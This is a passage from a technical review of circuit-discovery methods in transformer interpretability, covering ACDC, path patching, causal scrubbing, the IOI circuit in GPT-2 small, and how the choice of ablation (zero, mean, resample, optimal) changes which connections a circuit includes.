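Conmy and colleagues had to convert between the definitions to compare search methods. Their own algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), tests connections one by one, while the two older methods they compared it with work on components. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to switch off. They measured how well each method recovered the connections in circuits that people had found by hand, including a version of the IOI circuit with 1,041 connections.

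For HISP, the researchers kept the *k* highest-ranked components, counted every connection between two of them as part of the circuit, and repeated this for different values of *k*. As *k* grows, a connection enters the circuit when the lower-ranked of its two components does, so its score is in effect the lower of theirs. For SP, they likewise counted every connection between the components that the method left switched on.

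This conversion relies on the second inference above. Miller and colleagues point out that it may make a correct ranking of connections impossible, because two components can each matter while the connection between them doesn't. Cancellation causes the opposite error, in which a connection matters but one of its components has no measured effect. In the example, B has an effect of 1 and A has an effect of 0, so A → output would rank last, although cutting it changes the output by the same amount as cutting B → output. Miller and colleagues changed both methods to score connections directly.

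Conmy and colleagues also compared how well the methods recovered components, and the best method was not always the one that recovered connections best. With logit difference as the objective on the IOI task, HISP was best at recovering connections, with an area under the curve of 0.836 (a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5), followed by SP with 0.707 and ACDC with 0.589. SP was best at recovering components, with 0.797, followed by ACDC with 0.777 and HISP with 0.728. When the objective was KL divergence, ACDC was best at recovering both.

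*Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) derives connections from pairs of components instead. The weight of *u* → *v* is the effect of restoring both components to their clean values in the corrupted run, minus the effect of restoring *u* alone. The paper interprets a large positive weight as a sign that *v* passes on part of *u*'s effect. However, the weight also includes whatever *v* contributes independently. In the variant where B ignores A, restoring A gives 1 and restoring both gives 3, so A → B still gets a weight of 2.

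### Paths and causal scrubbing

With one copy of the input for each path, the output in the example is

output = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *x*₃

where *x*₁ feeds the path through A alone, *x*₂ the path through B alone, and *x*₃ the path through A and then B. Corrupting only *x*₁ gives 1, corrupting only *x*₂ gives 0, and corrupting only *x*₃ gives 3. Corrupting both *x*₁ and *x*₃ gives 2, just like ablating A.

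Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count a set of paths as unimportant if the paths cancel each other out. This classification depends on giving all the unimportant paths the same corrupted input, which they argue is a sensible default. If *x*₁ and *x*₃ were drawn independently from 0 and 1, the output could be 1, 2 or 3, and the two paths would no longer look unimportant. So cancellation can hide parts of the computation even at the path level.

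Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, is a stricter path-level test that also checks what each component is supposed to compute. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the component's output on one even input with its output on another should not change the model's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the tree, inside and outside the circuit, so it can reject a hypothesis that has the right paths but is wrong about what the components on them compute. The path patching of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is a special case in which the hypothesis doesn't specify what the components compute. It needs only one clean and one corrupted input at a time, while causal scrubbing generally uses more.

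Both methods generally take a lot of computation because the number of paths is exponential. Researchers can still test a small set of paths chosen by hand, because copies of a component that receive the same inputs can share one computation. Searching through every possible set is infeasible, since *n* paths can form 2ⁿ sets.

### Searching for paths

More recent methods search only part of this space. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects), measure one path at a time by passing along only the change that the path itself causes. For a path through A and then B, the steps are:

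change from A = A's corrupted output − A's normal output

change from B = B(normal input + change from A) − B(normal input)

The method then adds the change from B to the final residual stream and computes the logits. In the example, A's output falls by 1, so B's output rises by 1, and the model's output is 3. This matches the result from the tree, because A's direct contribution to the output stays clean.

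The algorithm finds candidates by working backwards from the output, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends, which can be false when effects cancel. In the example, the partial path B → output has an effect of 1, but the complete path input → B → output has an effect of 2, which the path through A partly offsets. With a threshold of 1.5, the search would stop at B and miss the complete path.

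On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method found 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the gap to there being far more possible edges than nodes. On a public benchmark, the version that uses corrupted prompts tied for the best circuit–model distance on this task, at 0.02 (lower is better). On Qwen-2.5, a model with more layers, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best method and 0.72 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in the larger model.

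The benchmark accepts only scores for connections, so each connection's score was the sum of the scores of its paths. In a linear model, that sum equals the effect of cutting the connection, and the information about separate paths is lost.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, look for chains of components behind general skills, such as induction. They argue that cutting single nodes or edges misses causal dependencies between components that work together. One problem they cite is non-transitivity, where one component affects a second and the second affects the output, but the first has no overall effect. They also say existing path patching can only ablate particular nodes or edges. That fairly describes patching from one sender to one receiver, but the tree method can corrupt any chosen path.

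To separate paths that meet at an MLP layer, they split its output into parts:

MLP(attention output + *x*) = MLP(attention output) + MLP(*x*) + compensation

The compensation term is whatever makes the equation exact. For example, if the layer is an AND gate, neither input has any effect alone, so the whole effect is in the compensation term, which the skill paths don't include.

Chen, Yang and colleagues then run ACDC on small groups of prompts and select the paths that appear in circuits for the original text but not in those for altered texts that don't involve the skill. The paths they select therefore still depend on a search that cuts connections one at a time. Removing these paths, between 325 and 622 for each skill, stopped the model from producing its original token on almost all samples. Removing 500 random paths had no comparable effect. The researchers acknowledge that the selected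 paths can't reproduce the full output on their own. Their result supports the claim that the paths are necessary for the skill, whereas most circuit claims are about sufficiency.

### What each definition is good for

The main argument for defining circuits by components is that a model has fewer components than connections. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers but 11,611 connections, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that this growth limits searches over connections to whole heads and MLP layers, while a search over components can go down to single neurons. A list of components is also enough for a researcher who mainly wants to know which heads to examine. *APP* (2025), which speeds up path patching, uses such a list for this purpose and treats the search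 for connections as separate but complementary research.

A method's name doesn't reliably indicate what kind of circuit it finds. In *APP*, path patching produces a list of components, while in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, it means replacing the value on a single connection. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues apply it to whole paths, which they argue are strictly more expressive than nodes. Paths are most useful when a hypothesis is about a sequence of steps, or when one component handles information from several sources and only some of it matters.

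Defenders of connections point out that one component can have several functions. Cutting one connection leaves a head's other functions intact, whereas ablating the whole head removes them all. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, cut connections in GPT-2 small to reduce the toxicity of its output. Setting 12 connections to zero lowered the average toxicity score from 0.944 to 0.567 on the prompts that had produced the most toxic text. The model's loss on ordinary web text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280.

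These 12 connections are a cut rather than a circuit in the usual sense. Li and colleagues distinguish a cut, which only has to block the route somewhere, from a set of connections that is sufficient for a behaviour, which must run all the way from input to output. In the example with A and B, cutting input → B alone reduces the output to 0, but keeping only input → B also gives 0, because nothing then reaches the output from B.

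## What a component is allowed to receive

When experimenters test a circuit, they have to decide whether each component receives everything it gets in the normal run or only what the rest of the circuit supplies. This choice determines which earlier components the circuit needs to include.

In a simple chain, the model's input feeds component C, C feeds D, and D feeds the output. C doubles the input, and D passes on what it gets from C. With a clean input of 1, both components output 2, and with a corrupted input of 0, both output 0. To test the circuit {D}, the experimenter ablates C. If the experimenter also inserts D's stored clean output, the model outputs 2, so the circuit doesn't need C. If D instead computes its output from what it now receives, the model outputs 0, so the circuit does need C.

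Inserting D's stored clean output tests whether that output is enough to produce the behaviour, while making D recompute its output tests whether the circuit can compute the clean value from the prompt. Faithfulness tests normally make the kept components recompute, because otherwise a circuit could pass while containing only the last components before the model's output. Stored values are more useful during a search, because they let the experimenter study one step at a time.

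### Working back through the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by repeating this step as they worked backwards from the output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" identified the three name movers first. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name, such as "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Stopping there and taking the name movers' outputs as given would have explained how the model writes "Mary" but not how it selects "Mary" over "John".

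To explain the choice, Wang and colleagues traced what the name movers receive through their queries only. The values seemed to do little more than copy the name at each position. They thought the keys at the right name probably held little information about the task, because that name comes early in the sentence. By patching the queries, they found four heads that attend mainly to the second "John", which they called "S-inhibition" heads (S is the subject, "John").

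The S-inhibition heads also depend on earlier heads, mostly through their values. Four heads had a significant effect through these values. Two are the duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Three more heads, with less clear attention patterns, acted through the S-inhibition heads' keys. No head had a significant direct effect through the S-inhibition heads' queries.

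Induction heads can find "went" only if something at that position records that "John" came before it. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two previous token heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* supports this finding for one of them, head 4.11, which ranks first among the heads that write to the keys of every induction head the paper identified in GPT-2.

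The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Position and main attention | Acts through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to", attending to "Mary" | The output directly |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to", lowering the score of the name they attend to | The output directly |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to", attending to various names | The output directly, mainly once the name movers are gone |
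| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to", attending to the second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John", attending to the first | Values of the S-inhibition heads (0.1, 3.0) or their keys (0.10) |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John", attending to "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads (5.5, 6.9) or their keys (5.8, 5.9) |
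| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", attending to the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads |

The earlier classes matter because the test makes the name movers recompute their outputs. The whole circuit has a logit difference of 3.10. Removing the two previous token heads lowers it to 1.31, and removing the four S-inhibition heads lowers it to 0.24, even though all the name movers remain. If the test had inserted the name movers' stored clean outputs, their contribution to the answer would have remained after either removal.

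Wang and colleagues also examined what the S-inhibition heads send. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, and found two signals. One carries the identity of the repeated name, and the other carries the position where it first appeared. The model's logit difference is roughly

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. The duplicate token and induction heads seem to supply the position. Giving them outputs with the wrong position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Giving them outputs for different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name from the second "John" itself, since they attend to it.

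### Inputs that the search skipped

The search skipped the name movers' keys, so it could not find heads that act mainly through them. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced both queries and keys on 256 IOI prompts. They found that very early heads add features at the position of the correct name that later help the name movers attend to it. Removing these features from the input of name mover 10.0 generally lowered the logit difference, so the keys carry useful information.

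Their method measures how much an earlier head changes a later head's attention scores. Those scores depend only on queries and keys, so the method can't show what a head receives through its values, which were the main route into the S-inhibition heads.

*Talking Heads* (2024) compared the model's weights to look for heads that send signals to the query of name mover head 9.9. Heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3 all had strong links to it, but none is in the IOI circuit. Matching weights show that one head can influence another, but not that it does so on a given task. When the researchers strengthened the signal from 8.3, head 9.9 attended more to the token that 8.3 attends to, but not consistently.

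### Three inputs for each head

The table of IOI heads depends on treating queries, keys and values as separate inputs. This choice also increases the number of connections in GPT-2 small from 11,611 to 32,491.

Other papers divide the model differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with only 2,041 connections, which is the total if all 12 heads in a layer share one input (870 connections into the attention layers, plus 1,171 into the MLP layers and the output). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) splits each head into query, key, value and output nodes.

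*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives separate nodes only to queries and keys. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of its values, so each term that enters through the values can remain separate in the output without passing through a node that mixes it with the others. In a small model with two attention blocks and two MLP layers, this increases the number of connections in the graph from 15 to 23.

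When a head's query, key and value inputs are separate, a circuit can keep or cut each of the three connections from an earlier head, which gives eight possibilities. Merging the inputs leaves only two, because the connections must be kept or cut together. A circuit with merged inputs therefore can't represent the claim that S-inhibition head 8.6 affects only the query of name mover 9.9. If it keeps the connection, it also keeps anything that 8.6 contributes to the keys and values of 9.9, so a good score doesn't show that the query connection was the one that mattered.

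A merged connection can also hide opposite effects. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help with the IOI task through the values of the S-inhibition heads, but their effect through the keys appears to be reversed, according to Wang and colleagues. Patching a merged connection would measure both effects at once, so the connection would look unimportant if they were about equal in size.

Treating a head's inputs separately also helps researchers find where an explanation falls short. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for the two induction heads in their small attention-only model. They began with the simplest account, in which the queries and values come straight from the token at the relevant position and the keys come only from a previous token head. They tested this account on each input alone, leaving the other two intact, and then on all three together. In a second round, they let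 every first-layer head pass on information about the relevant token, but limited the keys to the token just before.

| Input restricted | Effect explained by the simplest account | Effect explained in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The values and queries improved a lot, but the keys hardly did, which suggested that the keys needed information from further back in the text. The combined score alone would have shown that something was missing, but not from which input.

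### Freezing or recomputing what lies between

A sender's effect on a receiver also depends on what the experimenter does with the components between them. Suppose head H outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An MLP layer M reads H's output and doubles it, and a later head R reads the sum of the outputs of H and M, which is 3 on the clean prompt. The experimenter now replaces H's output with 0.

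If the experimenter freezes M at its clean output of 2, the input to R falls from 3 to 2, so the measured effect of H on R is 1. The remaining 2 belongs to the connection from M to R, so a circuit that accounts for the whole effect has to include M. If M recomputes, it outputs 0 and the input to R falls from 3 to 0. The measured effect of H is then 3, which includes M's contribution, and M does not appear in the circuit.

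Path patching in the IOI study froze the other heads and recomputed the MLP layers. Freezing the heads separated the circuit into stages. Previous token head 4.11, for example, influences the name movers through the induction and S-inhibition heads. If Wang and colleagues had recomputed those heads' outputs when measuring effects on the name movers' queries, 4.11 could have appeared to affect the name movers directly.

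The list of 26 members includes no MLP layers because of how Wang and colleagues set up the search. They recomputed the MLP layers, which made those layers part of the routes between heads, so the search could not pick them out as separate members. They concentrated on heads because only heads move information between positions, which the task requires. But the MLP layers still matter, since knocking out the first one alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP layer does little, but knocking out every MLP layer except the first takes the logit difference to −1.1.

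*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studied another task in the same model, made the opposite choice and treated all 12 MLP layers as possible members of the circuit. It used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 were the most important direct contributors to the output. The researchers then looked for the heads that supply a particular MLP layer by patching routes that pass through it, such as from a head to MLP 11 and on to the output.

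With the IOI procedure, a head that acts only through MLP 11 would count as acting directly on the output. Comparing the member lists of the two published circuits is therefore not enough to show that one task uses MLP layers and the other doesn't. Conmy and colleagues point out more generally that the connections in the chosen graph determine which effects count as direct and which as mediated.

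### Layer normalisation

Experimenters face the same choice with layer normalisation. As a simplification, suppose it only rescales every vector to length 1. Suppose also that the stream is the sum of (3, 0) from one component and (0, 4) from another. The sum has length 5, so the receiver gets (0.6, 0.8). If the experimenter removes (3, 0) but freezes the scale, the receiver gets (0, 0.8). If the experimenter recomputes the scale, the receiver gets (0, 1), so removing the first component's output has also made the second component's contribution larger.

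Wang and colleagues recomputed the normalisation during path patching, so their measured effects include changes of scale. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the normalisation before a head as part of that head. Franco and Crovella use the scale that the receiver applied in the normal run, so that they can credit each earlier head with a separate contribution. These contributions add up, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing one.

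Some newer models need an extra step before their heads can be treated as separate nodes. Google's Gemma-3 sums the outputs of a layer's heads and normalises the total before adding it to the residual stream. *Circuit Condensation* computes the normalisation scale from the total and applies it to each head's output. The scaled outputs then sum to exactly what the layer adds to the residual stream, although the size of each one depends on the other heads' outputs.

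### Partly clean inputs

During a test of a circuit, a component can receive clean information over some connections and corrupted information over others. Suppose that component D adds the outputs of components C and E, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. C and E each output 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the circuit includes C → D but not E → D, then D receives the clean 2 from C and the corrupted 0 from E, and outputs 1. D doesn't output this value in either the clean run, where it outputs 3, or the corrupted run, where it outputs 0.

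Any later component that reads D now receives 1 instead of 3, even if the circuit keeps that connection. This is because the test sends D's current output through the connection, as Hanna and colleagues note in their definition of faithfulness. Keeping a connection therefore doesn't guarantee that it carries its usual value.

An attention head can receive a stranger mix of inputs, because its query, keys and values can be corrupted separately. For example, a test could leave the query and keys of a name mover clean but take its values from the corrupted prompt "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The head would still attend to the position of "Mary" in the clean prompt, but the value there would now be the one for "Alice", so the head would copy "Alice" to the output.

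*Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that a model's internal values nearly determine one another, so almost any change to one of them creates a combination that the model would never produce by itself. The paper argues that an unusual combination isn't necessarily a problem, as long as later components process the replacement as they would a normal value.

A faithfulness score can't show whether the kept components behave as they normally do, because it compares only the final outputs. In the example, D's output is 2 too low. If another kept component's output were 2 too high, and both fed the output directly, the errors would cancel and the circuit would match the full model even though neither component did what it normally does. Researchers could check for this by comparing each kept component's output during the test with its output in the clean run.

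### Changing a signal for one head or for the whole model

The experiments on head 9.6 show how much the effect of a change can depend on which components receive it. Franco and Crovella first identified the part of an earlier head's output that helps determine where a later head attends, which they call a signal. A signal typically occupies fewer than 20 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so removing it barely alters the stream as a whole.

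They removed each signal in two ways. In a global intervention, they subtracted it from the earlier head's output, so every later component received the changed output. In a local intervention, they subtracted it only from the input of one later head. The difference is similar to that between patching a component and patching a connection, but these interventions change only a small part of the component's output.

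For most of the later heads tested, both interventions made the model worse at the IOI task. For name mover 9.6 at the final "to", removing the signals globally lowered the model's preference for the right name, as expected, but removing them only from the input of 9.6 raised it. Adding extra signal instead reversed both results.

The local intervention weakened head 9.6's attention as intended, and the more its attention score fell, the more the model's answer improved. On these prompts, the signals seem to help the model through other heads that receive them but hurt it through 9.6. A search that cuts connections into 9.6 one at a time would therefore classify those connections as harmful, while a search that ablates the senders would classify the senders as helpful.

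Franco and Crovella suggest that 9.6 has a different role from the other name movers, and say that it needs further study. Wang and colleagues' results for 9.6 are also odd. Removing name movers 9.9 and 10.0 leaves their circuit with a logit difference of 1.91, and removing 9.6 as well raises it to 2.11, even though their path patching had shown that the direct effect of 9.6 on the output favours the right name.

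The response of later heads might explain this. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the negative name movers lowered the right name's score less, and one began to raise it. If 9.6 normally causes later heads to lower that score by more than 9.6 itself raises it, weakening 9.6 would improve the answer. This would not explain why 9.6 behaves this way when 9.9 and 10.0 generally don't.

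## What is put in place of the removed parts

The worked examples so far mostly replace the removed parts with values from a corrupted prompt. Researchers also use zeros, random noise, averages and fitted constants. These replacements remove different information, so whether a part of the model belongs to a circuit can depend on the replacement.

### Five kinds of replacement

Zero ablation sets a component's output to a vector of zeros. This removes everything the component contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value. If a component's output is always near 5, later components never receive 0 in normal use and may respond to it unusually.

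Noise ablation adds random numbers, usually to the starting vectors of chosen tokens. The original vector is still part of the sum, so some of its information survives. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* measured this in GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model normally gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing their vectors with a constant lowered it to 8.7%.

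Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that both remove information that varies across the prompts and keep information that is constant. On IOI, the corrupted prompts also require a name at the end, so if a component's output carries that information, its replacement does too.

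An average also depends on which prompts are included. Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts, separately for each template and token position, with about seven prompts per template. Their averages kept information about sentence structure but mixed together information about different names.

Papers use the term "resample ablation" for two procedures. The replacement value can come from a paired corrupted prompt, as in the faithfulness tests described earlier, or from a random prompt for the same task. The difference matters on IOI because a random task prompt has its own right answer, usually the wrong name for the prompt being tested, while a corrupted prompt with three different names has no right answer.

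Optimal ablation replaces a removed part's output with a constant vector. The vector is the same for every prompt and is fitted to keep the model's output as close to normal as possible on average.

Suppose component C outputs 6 on half of a task's prompts and 4 on the other half. D, the only component that uses C's output, outputs ReLU(5 − C), which is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. The table shows D's output when an experimenter replaces C's output, and the average squared difference from D's normal output.

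| Replacement for C's output | D's output where it is normally 0 | D's output where it is normally 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 5 | 20.5 |
| Noise (add or subtract 2) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| Mean (5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Value from a prompt of the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal constant (4.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

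Replacing C's output with zero, the mean or the optimal constant gives D no information about which half the prompt belongs to, but the errors range from 0.25 to 20.5. Zero produces a large error because C never outputs anything near it. Using C's output on a prompt from the other half produces a larger error than using its output on a random prompt, because it always gives D the wrong information.

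Miller and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on prompts asking which of three sports a player plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used values from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those values pointed to the other player's sport.

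### A connection that carries only positions

The clearest case where the replacement determines what is in a circuit comes from a model whose workings are known in advance. The model, X-Proportion, was built with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Conmy and colleagues used it to test search methods, and Miller and colleagues re-examined it.

At each position in a string of letters, X-Proportion outputs the share of letters up to that point that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The MLP marks each "x", and the head averages the marks over the letters so far. To select those letters, the head also needs their positions, which it gets through a direct connection from the input.

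Whether this direct connection belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement:

- **Zero ablation.** The head loses the positions and can't tell which letters came earlier. If it gave all five letters equal weight, for example, it would output 2/5 everywhere. The circuit has to include the connection.
- **Resample ablation.** Another string, such as z, w, w, y, x, has different letters but the same five positions. The connection delivers the same position information as before, so the output doesn't change and the circuit can leave the connection out.

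Under mean ablation, the connection could stay outside the circuit if the average were computed separately for each position, because that would preserve the position information. A single average over all positions would give the head the same vector at every position, so the connection would have to be added back to the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on this model: ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP. All three replaced removed parts with resampled values or an approximation to them, but the "true" circuit was the one that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues instead took the circuit that resampling requires as the true one, and used their own versions of Subnetwork Probing and HISP, which score connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both on this model and on a second compiled model,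 which reverses a sequence.

The original test had therefore penalized the methods for leaving out a connection that made no difference under their own replacement values. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts is not enough to define the best circuit. The definition also depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task, which the choice of replacement determines even if the researcher didn't intend it to.

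### Is producing a name part of the IOI task?

The same question arises for IOI. To continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a model has to produce a name instead of a word like "the", and choose the right name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for producing a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the mechanism for choosing between names. Mean ablation over IOI-like prompts replaces the outputs of components outside the circuit with their averages, which still make a name more likely.

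This depends on the prompts as well as the type of ablation. If the replacement values came from sentences that don't call for a name, resampling would also remove the push toward predicting a name.

Whether a circuit includes a mechanism also depends on the score. A mechanism that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", so a researcher who scores circuits by logit difference could end up with a circuit that lacks this mechanism, even when using zero ablation. Detecting it requires a score that covers other words, such as the probability of "Mary" or the KL divergence from the model's normal output.

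The choice of replacement can greatly affect a circuit's size. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small with both kinds of replacement. ACDC discards a connection if cutting it changes the output by less than a threshold. The researchers measured this change by KL divergence, used the same threshold throughout, and repeated each search with the heads in different orders.

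| Replacement | Average connections kept | Share of all connections | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a corrupted prompt | 353.4 | 1.09% | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,194.7 | 6.76% | 87.50% |

Zero ablation kept about six times as many connections as resampling. Some of the extra ones probably carry information common to all IOI prompts, which resampling preserves. Others may be there only because a zero disturbs the components that receive it. The counts don't show how many connections each cause explains, so it would be a mistake to assume that all 1,841 extra connections help produce names.

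Some researchers accept a larger circuit because they want one that works alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues note that circuits found with patched values typically fail when everything outside them is set to zero, because the patched values had been supplying much of the original information. They call a part of the model that can do the task without patched values a "sheaf", a term from an earlier search method, DiscoGP. By this standard, a circuit that relies on averages from the rest of the model is incomplete.

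### The case for optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* argues that optimal ablation measures a component's importance better than other methods do. It starts from the question of how well the model could have done on the task without the component.

According to the paper, replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. It can delete information that later components need, and it can "spoof" those components by giving them information that is false or conflicts with what they receive from elsewhere. For instance, if a head's output carries "Mary" and is replaced with its output from a prompt about Alice, later components lose "Mary" and also receive "Alice". Only the deletion reflects what the component contributed, so a measure of importance should minimize spoofing.

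The paper calls an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the current prompt. Zeros, averages over the task, values from random task prompts and optimal constants all qualify. They all delete everything the component reveals about the prompt, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing. The optimal constant *a*\* is the one that minimises this damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(output with the component set to *a*, normal output)

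where *L* measures how different two outputs are. No total ablation can do less damage on average. A fixed replacement is itself a constant, and *a*\* is the best constant. With a random replacement, the expected damage is an average of the damage done by various constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term. In the toy example, always using 6 gives an error of 0.5, and so does always using 4. Choosing between them at random also gives 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the optimal constant.

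No formula gives *a*\* in a real model, so the researchers start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks.

The paper ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as substituting values from random task prompts, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By the paper's reasoning, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation of a typical component came from the replacement value rather than from lost information.

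The differences were also large for whole circuits. The researchers searched for the best circuits under each replacement and compared the circuits that had 1,000 connections. Optimal ablation gave a KL divergence 88% lower than values from random task prompts, 62% lower than averages, and 32% lower than values from paired corrupted prompts.

The first two results show how large the gap is, but its direction follows from the definition of optimal ablation. The third is more informative because the proof doesn't cover it. A paired prompt shares its template, place and object with the prompt under test, so its values still carry some information about that prompt. The optimal constants did better even though they carry none.

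Optimal constants also showed more clearly where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The researchers removed the information about a subject, restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. When they used noise to remove the information, the best group of layers restored 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0% on average. When they used optimal constants, the best group restored 42.6%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 restored 1.7% on average.

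Another argument in the paper relies on circuits people found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the published IOI circuit had 29% less damage than the published one. Under the other three replacements, circuits smaller than the published one had 84–85% less damage than it did. The paper presents this as evidence for optimal ablation, since a circuit based on careful study presumably contains the important parts. This evidence is weaker than the proof because the search for the IOI circuit skipped some inputs, including the name movers' keys.

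### Why one replacement may not suit every purpose

In optimal ablation, the best constants depend on which parts are in the circuit, so ACDC would have to refit them for every candidate circuit it considers, which would take far too much computation. Only methods that learn the circuit and the constants together can use optimal ablation during a search.

A more serious problem is that optimal ablation fits its constants to the task. A constant trained on IOI prompts can raise the scores of names in general, because the answer to every IOI prompt is a name. The circuit can then do the task without the mechanism that normally raises those scores. Optimal ablation is a good way to measure a component's prompt-specific contribution, but it would be a poor choice for a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that produces names.

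Miller and colleagues hold that often no replacement is clearly correct. They also warn against judging a search method by its overlap with a "true" circuit found with different replacement values. The proof for optimal ablation doesn't contradict this, because it compares replacements only after someone has fixed the task and decided that importance means lost information about the prompt.

### Averages over ordinary text

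In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) chose mean ablation for another reason. They studied small models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing everything else at its average over the pretraining text (the general body of code the model was trained on). This average doesn't preserve information merely because all the prompts for one task share it.

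One of their tasks shows what paired prompts can miss. The model sees a variable that starts out as either a set or a string, and later has to continue the variable's name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Its circuit works in two steps:

1. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string.
2. A second head, at the end of the prompt, uses the name to find that place and copies the type from it.

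The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name and differ only in the type, so patching between them can't detect a component that carries only the name. The circuit then leaves out the step that copies the name, although the model needs that step to find the right line. Replacing the removed parts with their average over ordinary code removes the name, which brings the step into the circuit. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores by patching between paired prompts, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

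Gao and colleagues also answer three objections to mean ablation from the developers of causal scrubbing. The first is that averages can put the model into states that never occur normally. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the parts it excludes, and that an abnormal value should then hurt the score more often than help it. The second is that mean ablation affects the score unpredictably. They accept that it may add variation, but think it unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The third is that averaging can remove variation the model needs. To guard against this, they also ablated the circuit itself and confirmed that the model then did badly.

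These replies mostly concern circuits that pass the test when they should fail. An abnormal average could still make a good circuit fail, or force it to include extra parts that offset the disturbance, as in the spoofing problem. Gao and colleagues also concede that mean ablation is a weaker test than replacing each excluded part with any value it takes on ordinary text. That stronger test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

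### The same heads under eight rules

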